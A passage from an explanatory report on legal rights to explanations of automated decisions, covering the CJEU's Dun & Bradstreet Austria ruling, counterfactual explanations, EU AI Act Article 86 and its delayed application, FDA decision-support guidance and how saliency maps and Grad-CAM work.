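The expert also wanted D&B to add a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), who advised the Court of Justice on the case, adds in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the list had to cover at least 25 comparable people, without anonymising them. The Vienna court agreed that CK needed some such way to check the information, because otherwise any company could answer an access request incorrectly and the right would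 be worthless. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

### When a score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice first put CK's case on hold to decide another one, about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Credit agencies usually calculate a score and leave the decision to their customers, so an agency could argue that it had made no decision. In December 2023 the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. D&B's scoring could therefore fall under Article 22 even though the phone operator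 turned CK down. The judgment leaves unclear how much weight a lender can give a score before it draws strongly on it. Article 22 applies whether or not anyone invokes it, and breaches can lead to large fines. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under the article.

### The dispute over whether the right existed

If a company makes an automated decision because a contract requires it or the person consented, Article 22(3) gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. It does not mention an explanation. The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71. Recitals are the introductory passages of an EU law, which help courts interpret the law but are not binding by themselves.

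Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi built on this in a 2017 paper in *International Data Privacy Law*, where they denied that the GDPR contained any right to an explanation of automated decisions. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining a specific decision. Articles 13 and 14 also require "meaningful information about the logic involved", but they apply around the time a company obtains someone's data, typically before it has decided anything, so there the phrase can only refer to the system in general. They argued that the same words in Article 15 should mean the same thing, and that the GDPR gave people at most a right to be informed about the system.

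Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year with *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, that is, it must help her exercise her rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation were separate, because someone who fully understands how a system works and knows her own data can work out why it produced her result. That is true of a short formula but much less so of a large neural network.

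Richard de la Tour cited both papers and followed Selbst and Powles in reading the phrase functionally. The Court of Justice of the EU adopted his conclusion and held that Article 15(1)(h) contains "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the decision-making mechanism works and the result it produced for the person. Its main argument was that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Recital 71 supported this reading, but the Court based the right on Article 15, which is binding.

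The judgment therefore settles whether the right exists and whether it extends to individual decisions. It defines the right only for automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22. Someone whom a bank employee refuses after glancing at a score may have to show first that the employee drew strongly on it. (The EU AI Act contains a separate right in its Article 86.)

### What an explanation must contain

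A company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. The Court arrived at "procedure" and "principles" by comparing translations of the GDPR, since the Czech and Polish versions use words with those meanings where the English has "logic". The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, so a plausible story about why somebody like CK might be a bad risk would not be enough.

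The explanation also has to be concise and easy to understand. The Court of Justice of the EU said that merely communicating a complex formula fails this test, and so does a detailed description of every step. A company therefore can't just hand over the expert's list without making it intelligible. The Court also quoted guidelines from European data protection authorities, which advised that companies need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm. But however complicated its model is, a company must describe the procedure so that the person can understand which of her personal data it used. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court added "and how they have been used", but the release isn't binding.

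It is difficult to explain a large model's decision both faithfully and concisely, as American refusal letters show, and the Court did not say how much a company may omit. Richard de la Tour wanted explanations to give the criteria and their weights. The Court did not explicitly require weights, so national courts will have to decide whether a company can just list the data it used or must add something like the feature attributions that American lenders use.

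The Court gave more specific directions about the contradiction in CK's case. If the Vienna court finds that D&B withheld the profile it actually sent to the phone operator, CK can demand that profile under her ordinary right of access to her data. D&B must also explain how it arrived at that profile and why the result differed from the one it had given her.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

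Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a company's trade secrets. Richard de la Tour notes that Austria's Supreme Court treats profiling algorithms as trade secrets, so credit agencies could use this rule to refuse almost anyone who asked how their score was calculated.

The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. It can release all or part of the information, but the balancing should not leave the applicant with nothing.

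This stops the company from deciding alone what is secret, but CK may still never see the evidence that decides her case, which had worried the Vienna court. She cannot point out a mistake in a formula that only the judges see. Richard de la Tour expected few such conflicts, because he thought an explanation for a lay person should not include the algorithm. The conflict is more serious for the expert's 25 comparison cases, which consist entirely of other people's data.

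### Counterfactual explanations

In paragraph 62, the Court suggested that for profiling like CK's, a national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This kind of counterfactual explanation appeals to companies because they can give it without revealing a formula.

Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed counterfactuals as an answer to the problem of opaque models in a 2018 paper with Chris Russell, *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change something to get a better result next time. The method looks for the smallest change to a person's data that would produce the desired output:

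arg min_x′ max_λ λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, x the person's data, x′ the altered data, y′ the desired output and d a measure of the distance between x and x′. The first term grows when the altered data miss the desired output, and the second grows when they stray from the person's real data. In practice, the computer finds the best x′ for some value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

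Suppose a phone company gives two points for each thousand euros of monthly income and one point for each year at the present address, and approves anyone with at least 10 points. An applicant who earns €3,000 a month and has lived at her address for two years gets 2 × 3 + 2 = 8 points, so the company refuses her. The company can truthfully tell her that it would have approved her with an income of €4,000, or that it would have approved her with four years at her address, since either change would have given her 10 points.

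How the method measures distance determines which one it finds. One option is to add up the changes in the two inputs, with income in thousands of euros. With this measure and a λ of 1, the method finds an income of €3,875, which gives 9.75 points and is not quite enough. With a λ of 10, it finds €3,987.50, which gives 9.975 points. As λ rises further, the income approaches €4,000 and the score approaches 10. The method doesn't change the years at the address, because gaining a point takes half a unit of distance through income and a whole unit through residence.

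If the company records income in euros instead, the same raise counts as a change of 1,000, and the method recommends two more years at the address. The choice of unit shouldn't determine the explanation, so Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell divide each change by that input's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance between people's values and the middle value. The last column of the table assumes a deviation of €1,000 for income and four years for residence.

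| Altered application | Distance, income in thousands | Distance, income in euros | Distance, adjusted for spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4,000 and 2 years | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| €3,000 and 4 years | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| €3,500 and 3 years | 1.5 | 501 | 0.75 |

The adjustment removes the dependence on units, but it makes the recommendation depend on how much other customers differ from one another. If residence varied by only one year, the distance for two more years would rise to 2 and the method would recommend the higher income. Neither recommendation depends on what the applicant could manage. She may find it easier to wait two years than to increase her income by a third, or she may be about to move.

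### Which counterfactual to give

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended giving people several different counterfactuals, so that they could find one that suits them. The Court did not say how many a company must provide or who should choose them. If the company chooses, it can pick those that raise the fewest questions.

Some counterfactuals describe changes that nobody can make, such as "You would have been approved if you were ten years younger." An applicant cannot use this to get a phone, but it could help her contest the decision, because it shows that the company counted her age against her. Developers who leave inputs like age out of the search for counterfactuals, so that people receive only advice they can act on, may therefore hide the best grounds for a complaint.

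Suppose the company requires 10 points from women but only 8 from men. The applicant, with her 8 points, would have been approved if she were a man. The counterfactuals about income and residence are still true, but if they are all she receives, she has no reason to suspect discrimination. The ruling gives her some protection, because paragraph 61 requires the company to let her understand which of her data it used, which would include her sex. A company that disclosed only the counterfactual about income would be relying on paragraph 62 and ignoring paragraph 61.

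Even advice that the applicant can follow may fail, because a counterfactual assumes that everything else stays the same. If she moves to another city for a job that pays €4,000, her years at her address fall to zero. She then has 8 points again, and the company refuses her. She would have needed a job that paid €5,000. The company may also have changed its formula by the time she reapplies.

Counterfactuals also reveal little about the mechanism. Suppose another company has no points system and approves anyone who earns at least €4,000 or has lived at the same address for at least four years. It would give the applicant the same two counterfactuals. But someone with €3,500 and three years at one address would pass under the points system, with 7 + 3 = 10 points, and fail under the other rule. So the applicant can't tell from the counterfactuals whether partial progress on both would help.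 They also don't explain why the company cares how long she has lived somewhere, which she might want to dispute.

It is therefore doubtful that one counterfactual always explains the "procedure and principles actually applied". The Court said only that a national court "could" find this kind of information sufficiently transparent and intelligible. The Court may also have meant more than a single sentence, since its reference to a variation in the data "taken into account" could mean showing the effect of each input.

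### Who can check the explanation

CK had reason to doubt D&B's explanation only because it contradicted what had happened to her. If the company had given her a poor score along with the same claim about equal weighting, she could not have told whether the claim was true.

Suppose the phone company in the example falsely tells the applicant that it adds monthly income in thousands of euros to years of residence, with equal weight, and requires a total of at least 7. Her total is 5, which fits the refusal. Under this rule she would need either €5,000 a month or four years at her address. In fact €4,000 a month would be enough, but nothing in the letter shows this. If she waits two years and reapplies, the company will approve her, and she will probably conclude that the explanation was true.

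Someone with access to the model could expose the false rule in one run by entering an income of €4,000 and two years of residence. The model approves this application, although the rule gives it only 6 points out of 7. Records of other customers would work too, if they included a person with those figures whom the company had approved. The expert's comparison list was meant to allow this check. Past records also have an advantage, because a company could show an inspector a different model from the one it used, but would find it harder to replace the scores it issued before the dispute.

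An applicant can do neither by herself. Richard de la Tour thought the law should give her enough information to verify an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the company's method and the result. The Vienna court had asked about this directly, but the Court of Justice answered the question together with two others and included no such test. The Court said only that people can check, under another part of Article 15, whether their personal data are correct. CK can therefore find out whether D&B has the wrong address for her, but the ruling does not require that she be able to check how much her address counted.

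Data protection authorities and courts are responsible for checking the explanation. The GDPR entitles authorities to all the information they need for their work, and a court can appoint an expert, as the Vienna court did. Both can examine secret formulas and other people's scores. But the ruling does not require them to test whether an explanation is faithful, and an applicant who has received a plausible letter has little reason to ask them to. The Court of Justice does not decide the dispute, so it left the Vienna court to determine what D&B had to tell CK.

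### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The package includes changes to Article 22's exception for automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. A phone company could ask an employee to review each application, so automation is arguably never strictly necessary. The Commission wanted to clarify that a company may fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

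Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), of the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could then become lawful simply because a company's business model depends on it. The right to an explanation would remain, and more people might be entitled to one as companies automated more decisions. But they would have to rely more on that right for protection, because they could less often argue that the company should not have automated the decision at all.

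The governments of the member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seem less keen on the change. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council draft that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. But the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised draft from May, kept a recital with the Commission's point that a company is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could make it. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) notes that recitals are not binding text but can influence interpretation. In CK's case, for example, the Court used one to support the right to an explanation.

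In Parliament, a joint draft report from two committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The two will start negotiating once Parliament has agreed its position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

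The Council also wants to make it easier for companies to deal with excessive access requests, which could include requests for an explanation because the right to an explanation is part of the right of access. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a company could treat a request as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention", for example when someone sends many near-identical requests only to cause harm. A single request like CK's would hardly qualify. Companies might try this argument against applicants who coordinate their requests and compare the answers, which is one of the few ways to test a scoring rule without a regulator's help. They would still have to show that the applicants meant to abuse the right, and checking whether an explanation is true is a legitimate reason to ask.

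## High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The GDPR makes a company explain its automated decisions, but the company may have bought the model and know little about it. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also puts duties on developers. Under the Act, the provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, and the deployer uses it (definitions reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Most of the Act's rules on explanation concern high-risk systems. Some are products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts, or safety components of those products (Annex I). Others are used for sensitive purposes, such as scoring borrowers, marking exams and selecting job applicants (Annex III).

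Suppose a retailer advertises a job and receives 200 applications. It ranks them with a system bought from a software company, so the software company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. The system gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100, and the retailer's recruiter reads the top 20 applications and rejects the rest. One applicant comes 61st with 58 points. The system took off 15 points for a two-year gap in her employment, when she was caring for her father. Without that deduction, she would have come 14th.

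### What the provider must tell the deployer

Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.

The software company therefore has to tell the retailer what a score of 58 points means. The score might estimate the chance that past recruiters would have invited someone with this CV to an interview, rather than how well she would do the job. If the company knows the system is less reliable for people with career breaks, it should state this in the instructions.

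The retailer can learn all this without knowing anything about the model's internals. Article 11 and Annex IV separately require the provider to document the system's design, logic and parameters, but that documentation is for the authorities. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose system has no explanation tool could argue that it has nothing to describe.

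### What the human overseer must be able to interpret

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a recruiter uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants, for example, the provider and the deployer share responsibility for the recruiter's ability to oversee the ranking. Applicants benefit from good oversight, but Article 14 gives them no right to demand anything.

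To interpret the 58 points correctly, the recruiter needs to know that the model deducted 15 points for the employment gap. She could then read the CV, decide that caring for a parent is no reason to reject someone, and put the applicant back in 14th place. She needs a local explanation for this, but not the model's weights. General instructions that gaps lower the score would not show how many points this applicant lost. The explanation must also be faithful, because she would have no reason to step in if the screen attributed the deduction to missing skills.

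Article 14 doesn't quite require either. It directs providers to take into account the "interpretation tools and methods available", which implies that such tools exist but doesn't require one. Experiments would have to show whether a tool helps the recruiter notice mistakes. It wouldn't help in this example, because she never opens the 61st application.

### What the affected person can find out

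Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, this right covers only decisions that deployers base on the output of a system listed in Annex III, excluding critical infrastructure systems. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

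A good answer would be that a ranking system scored all 200 applicants, that the recruiter read only the top 20, and that the applicant came 61st but would have come 14th without the employment gap. The retailer can describe the system's role without technical knowledge, since this concerns its own procedure. The reasons for the score are harder to give. Article 86 doesn't require a formula or an account of the model's internals, but in practice the retailer has to get the reasons from the software company's product, and the software company has no obligation to the applicant under this article.

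Article 86 does not specify what information a company must provide, as Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report for the Austrian government. The retailer might write: "An AI system supported our assessment. The main elements were your qualifications and experience." This is clear and may be true, but it is no use to her. Article 86 requires explanations to be "meaningful", which ought to rule out both this answer and a false one, but it has no equivalent of the American rule that reasons for refusing credit must "accurately describe" the factors scored.

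The right also depends on how much the system contributed to the decision. Recital 171 refers to decisions based mainly on the system's output. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for the same Austrian ministry, interprets the article itself more broadly, as covering any use that by its nature can substantially influence the result. On this reading, the article would apply even when a recruiter reads all 200 applications with the scores beside them.

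Another dispute concerns Article 6(3), which exempts some Annex III systems that don't materially influence decisions, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task. Most commentators think the exemption also removes the right to an explanation. The difficulty is that a company could then avoid giving explanations just by claiming that it had used the system in a minor way. Wendehorst and Dorffner suggest a compromise in which only the provider's classification counts. If the software company sold a high-risk system, the retailer can't escape Article 86 by arguing that it used the scores lightly. (The exemption wouldn't help in this example anyway, because it never covers systems that profile people.)

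### Whether Article 86 already applies

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation defers Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III, including Articles 13, 14 and 26, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The regulation became law separately from the proposed changes to the GDPR.

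Going by Article 113 alone, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets that date for the whole Act, with exceptions that do not include Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gave the same date before the Omnibus amended the Act.

But Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in the deferred Section 1. The retailer could argue that no recruitment system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could reply that Annex III plainly lists recruitment systems, and that the legislature would have deferred Article 86 if it had wanted to, since it gave Articles 102 to 110 their own date in the same amendment.

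The transitional rule, Article 111(2), is a bigger obstacle for the applicant. It covers high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply. As amended, it says that "this Regulation" applies to operators of those systems only if the systems' designs change significantly from that date, except for the rules on prohibited practices. The Act's definition of operators includes deployers, such as the retailer. Every recruitment system in use today went on the market before December 2027, so on a literal reading the retailer owes the applicant nothing under Article 86 yet. If the software company never changes the design significantly, the retailer may never owe her anything. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the designs change.

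The grace period can arguably be read more narrowly, as not covering Article 86. A recital describes it as giving providers enough time and mentions relief from additional obligations and certification, but explaining a single rejection requires no new certificate. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the rule as sparing existing systems the "high-risk obligations", which may or may not include Article 86. The guide advises companies to check the date of each obligation separately, but does not discuss the date for Article 86.

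The right is therefore formally in force, but an applicant would probably have trouble enforcing it against a private employer in 2026. If she succeeded, the retailer would owe her an explanation more than a year before the software company had to make its system interpretable.

Someone whose request for an explanation under Article 86 is ignored would need an authority to complain to. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), national market surveillance authorities gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but can use them only once member states have set the authorities up. The Act's list of offences with EU-wide maximum fines does not include Article 86, so the penalty for ignoring a request depends largely on national law.

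### Standards and guidelines

Late technical standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. If a provider follows an official European standard, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A standard for Article 14, for example, could state what an overseer's screen has to show. The European Union acknowledged in July 2026 that the standards and the national authorities were behind schedule, and asked the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time for the new dates.

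Even finished standards would not settle what the retailer must tell the applicant. The presumption of conformity covers the requirements for the systems themselves, in Section 2 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is a duty on deployers and falls outside that section. The Commission must also publish guidelines on high-risk duties. Since the Omnibus added Article 26, these must cover Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, but not Article 86.

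The European consumer organisation BEUC wants the EU to fill this gap. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that without clear guidelines the right could become a mere formality. It asks for guidelines under which:

- deployers give explanations without waiting for a request
- a deployer that thinks it owes no explanation has to say why, within a short deadline
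- people who receive an explanation that suggests a breach can go on to complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85.

In the Vienna phone contract case, the Court of Justice derived a right to an explanation from people's need to contest decisions. BEUC thinks the same reasoning applies to the AI Act, and that an explanation under the Act should enable people to recognise a breach of their rights. It also cites an earlier ruling, *Ligue des droits humains*, that people need enough information to decide whether going to court is worthwhile.

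This is a good argument against the retailer's vague letter. An applicant who reads only that her "experience" was considered can't tell that the system penalised her for caring for a relative, so she has no reason to ask whether that was discrimination.

BEUC goes further, saying that an explanation could reveal that a system used biased data or wasn't properly validated. The retailer may not know about either problem. Even a faithful account of why one applicant scored 58 doesn't show whether the training data were representative. Checking that would require comparing many applicants and having access to the provider's records. Guidelines could recommend that deployers pass on what they know, but they can't turn a duty to explain "the main elements of the decision" into a duty to audit the system. The Omnibus provides another way to get this information. Equality bodies and other authorities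 that protect fundamental rights can ask a market surveillance authority for a system's documentation, and that authority must obtain it from the provider if necessary.

### What Article 86 adds to the GDPR

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC notes that this excludes cases covered by the GDPR's right to an explanation. That right has expanded since the AI Act was drafted. When the European Parliament introduced Article 86 in its amendments of June 2023, many lawyers thought the GDPR's rules on automated decisions no longer applied once a person had genuinely reviewed the case, even if that person tended to defer to the computer. Six months later, the SCHUFA ruling extended those rules to scores that someone else relies on heavily to make a decision. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, the ruling removed much of the need for a separate right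 in the AI Act.

The rejected applicant's case shows how little Article 86 may add to the GDPR. The recruiter opened only the top 20 applications, so the ranking decided her case. She can probably rely on the GDPR, which applies regardless of the AI Act's timetable and requires the retailer to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. That requirement is stricter than any in Article 86.

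If the recruiter had read every application and used the scores as one consideration among several, the GDPR might not apply. Whether Article 86 applied would depend on recital 171. If a decision must rest mainly on the system's output to qualify, almost every qualifying decision will also draw strongly on that output, and Article 86 adds almost nothing to the GDPR. Wendehorst and Dorffner reject that result because they do not think the legislature can have meant to pass a useless rule. This is a standard argument in legal interpretation, but it does not show how much wider than the GDPR the article is meant to be.

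Article 86 may also require the explanation to cover more, because it applies to the decision as a whole, including the part that people played, as well as the system's role. Suppose the recruiter read the application, ignored the score and rejected the applicant because she lived too far away. Even a perfect account of the 58 points would mislead her, whereas an explanation of the main elements of the decision would have to mention the distance. It is doubtful that she could still demand that explanation, though, since the retailer would say that it had not based the decision on the system's output.

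### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

Companies that want to comply still have to choose an explanation method. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) ranks ten post hoc methods by how well they match the Act's requirements. The paper started with more than 100 algorithms covered by 30 surveys and kept the algorithms that at least ten of the surveys mentioned.

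The researchers rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties in three groups. Faithfulness covers whether an explanation names only inputs that mattered, omits none that did, and gives the model's full rationale. Robustness covers whether similar cases get similar explanations and whether someone can manipulate the explanations. Complexity covers brevity and level of detail. They then decided which properties each article requires. In their reading, an explanation under Article 86 has to be short but need not give the full rationale, while Articles 13 and 14 require reasonable completeness and set no limit on length.

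For each group of properties, a method's score is

w = Σ λ_s × score_s / Σ λ_s

where score_s is its rating on property s divided by 5, and λ_s is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for one that the law requires only in part. The overall score is the average over the groups that the article requires. For example, Anchors, a method that looks for a short if-then rule that is enough to produce the output, has a rating of 1 for stability, which Article 86 requires in full, and 3 for resistance to manipulation, which it requires in part. Its robustness score is (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5, or 0.33.

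The table gives the results of this calculation under Article 86 for five of the methods. RuleSHAP uses SHAP to choose a set of rules, and DiCE produces several counterfactuals.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
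| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also scored highest for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for the technical documentation (0.76). ChatGPT 4o drafted the ratings behind these scores, and the three researchers revised every one after consulting the literature. They did not run any of the methods on a model to get the scores. They say the ratings are meaningful only relative to one another and that the scores do not prove compliance.

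Sovrano and colleagues shifted each legal weight by up to 0.2, and the rankings stayed the same. But they did not vary the ratings, which matter more. SHAP leads under Article 86 because it received the maximum rating of 5 both for naming only relevant inputs and for missing none. If both ratings were 3, its overall score would be 0.67 and Anchors would be slightly ahead.

The experiments on credit models give some reason to question the maximum. A 5 may be fair for finding the inputs that mattered, which some SHAP tools did well in Blattner and Spiess's tests. But given the results of Bilodeau and colleagues, it looks too generous for telling applicants what to change. The literature can't settle this for a particular ranking system, so the retailer would have to test the explanations on that system, for instance by removing the employment gap from the application and checking whether the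 score rises by 15 points.

The scores also cover only part of what Article 86 requires. The applicant cannot learn from any method in the table that the recruiter stopped reading after the 20th application, because that is a fact about the retailer's procedure, not the model.

### General-purpose models and the Korean alternative

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, differently. Under Article 53, their providers must document how they trained and tested a model, give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, and publish a summary of the training data. These obligations have applied since August 2025, according to Holistic AI's text of Article 113, though the Future of Privacy Forum notes that providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

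These documents are for the AI Office, which supervises such models, and for other companies. They describe what the developer did, such as its design choices and what it trained the model to optimise, but not the computations the model learned. Nobody has to explain an individual output. If the software company had built its ranking system on a language model, it would receive documentation about that model, but no explanation of why one applicant came 61st. It would still have to meet Article 13 for its own product, even though the model's developer may not be able to explain the model either.

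South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, explicitly allows for this problem. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, including systems used in hiring and lending, must have a plan for explaining the final result, the main criteria behind it and the training data in outline, but only as far as this is technically feasible.

Unlike the Korean rule, Article 86 has no exception for cases where an explanation isn't feasible. A European retailer that can't find out why its system rejected an applicant must stop using the system or risk breaking the law, so it has a reason to buy one it can explain. The Korean rule weakens that incentive, but it also puts less pressure on companies to invent a plausible reason when they don't have a faithful one. Its effect depends on what counts as feasible. A company can run SHAP or LIME on almost any model that ranks applicants, so some explanation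 will nearly always be feasible. If the rule requires a faithful explanation, someone has to decide how thoroughly the company must test whether it is faithful.

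## Explanations of medical AI for clinicians

A law can also reward explanations instead of requiring them. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that recommends diagnoses or treatments from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption depends on the assumption that a clinician who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when the recommendation is wrong. The AI Act's duty of human oversight depends on much the same assumption. Several experiments have tested this assumption, many of them with the heat maps that accompany AI models for medical images.

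### What counts as a sufficient basis

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, replaced a version from earlier the same month. It isn't binding, but it explains how the agency interprets the four conditions in the Act. Exempt software must:

- not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram
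- display or analyse medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines
- support health professionals or give them recommendations, without replacing their judgement
- let them review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

For the last condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the purpose, the intended users and patients, and the inputs it needs. It should also describe in plain language how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the general method, the data, and the results of clinical studies. The output should give relevant information about the individual patient and show anything missing or unexpected in the inputs.

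One of the FDA's examples is software that applies practice guidelines to list treatment options for kidney failure. It shows the clinician how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria and whether the medical record lacked any information the software needed. A clinician who knows the guidelines can redo the matching herself.

The condition is harder to apply to a neural network. The FDA says that seeing how the logic applied to the patient helps clinicians understand a recommendation, and it recommends that developers provide adequate background information however complex or secret their software is. But it does not name an explanation method or ask anyone to test whether an explanation is faithful. A developer could describe the training data, report good trial results and display the patient's blood pressure and age without explaining how the network combined those two values.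 Most of this information would help a clinician judge whether the software works in general, but not whether it is right about a particular patient.

Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA intends to enforce the device rules against software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, but not against software that predicts a patient's future risk of such events from information such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. According to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, the agency has moved urgency from the third condition to the fourth, without defining which decisions are time-critical. The FDA is also concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which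 it says gets worse under time pressure.

The first condition of the exemption excludes all software that analyses X-rays, scans or photographs of skin, however good its explanations are, so a developer can't avoid device regulation by adding a heat map to an image model. Experiments with heat maps are still relevant to the exemption, because they test whether clinicians who see part of the basis for a model's advice can tell when to disregard it.

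### How heat maps work

A heat map is a feature attribution for an image. It colours the parts of the image that mattered most to the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, calculated one from the gradient of the model's score with respect to each pixel:

M_ij = |∂S_c / ∂I_ij|

where S_c is the score for a class c, such as pneumonia, and I_ij is the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the pneumonia score by 0.02, its gradient is 2. The computer finds the gradients for all pixels in a single pass backwards through the network. For colour images, the map uses the largest value among the pixel's colour channels.

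The vertical bars take the absolute value of the gradient, so a pixel with a gradient of −2 looks as important as one with a gradient of 2. The map also shows only which pixels would change the score most if they became slightly brighter or darker. These are not necessarily the pixels the model based its score on.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works with larger regions. An image network computes many feature maps, which are grids of numbers that show how strongly some learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps A^k from the last layer that still keeps track of location, and gives each one a weight:

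α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y_c / ∂A^k_ij

where y_c is the score for class c and Z is the number of cells in the grid. The weight is the average rate at which the score rises as the pattern gets stronger. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero, which is what the function ReLU does:

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

Suppose a pneumonia model has only two feature maps, each with four cells. The first responds to cloudy areas and has a weight of 0.5. The second responds to clear lung tissue and has a weight of −1.

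| Part of the X-ray | Cloudy | Clear | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Upper right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower left | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower right | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

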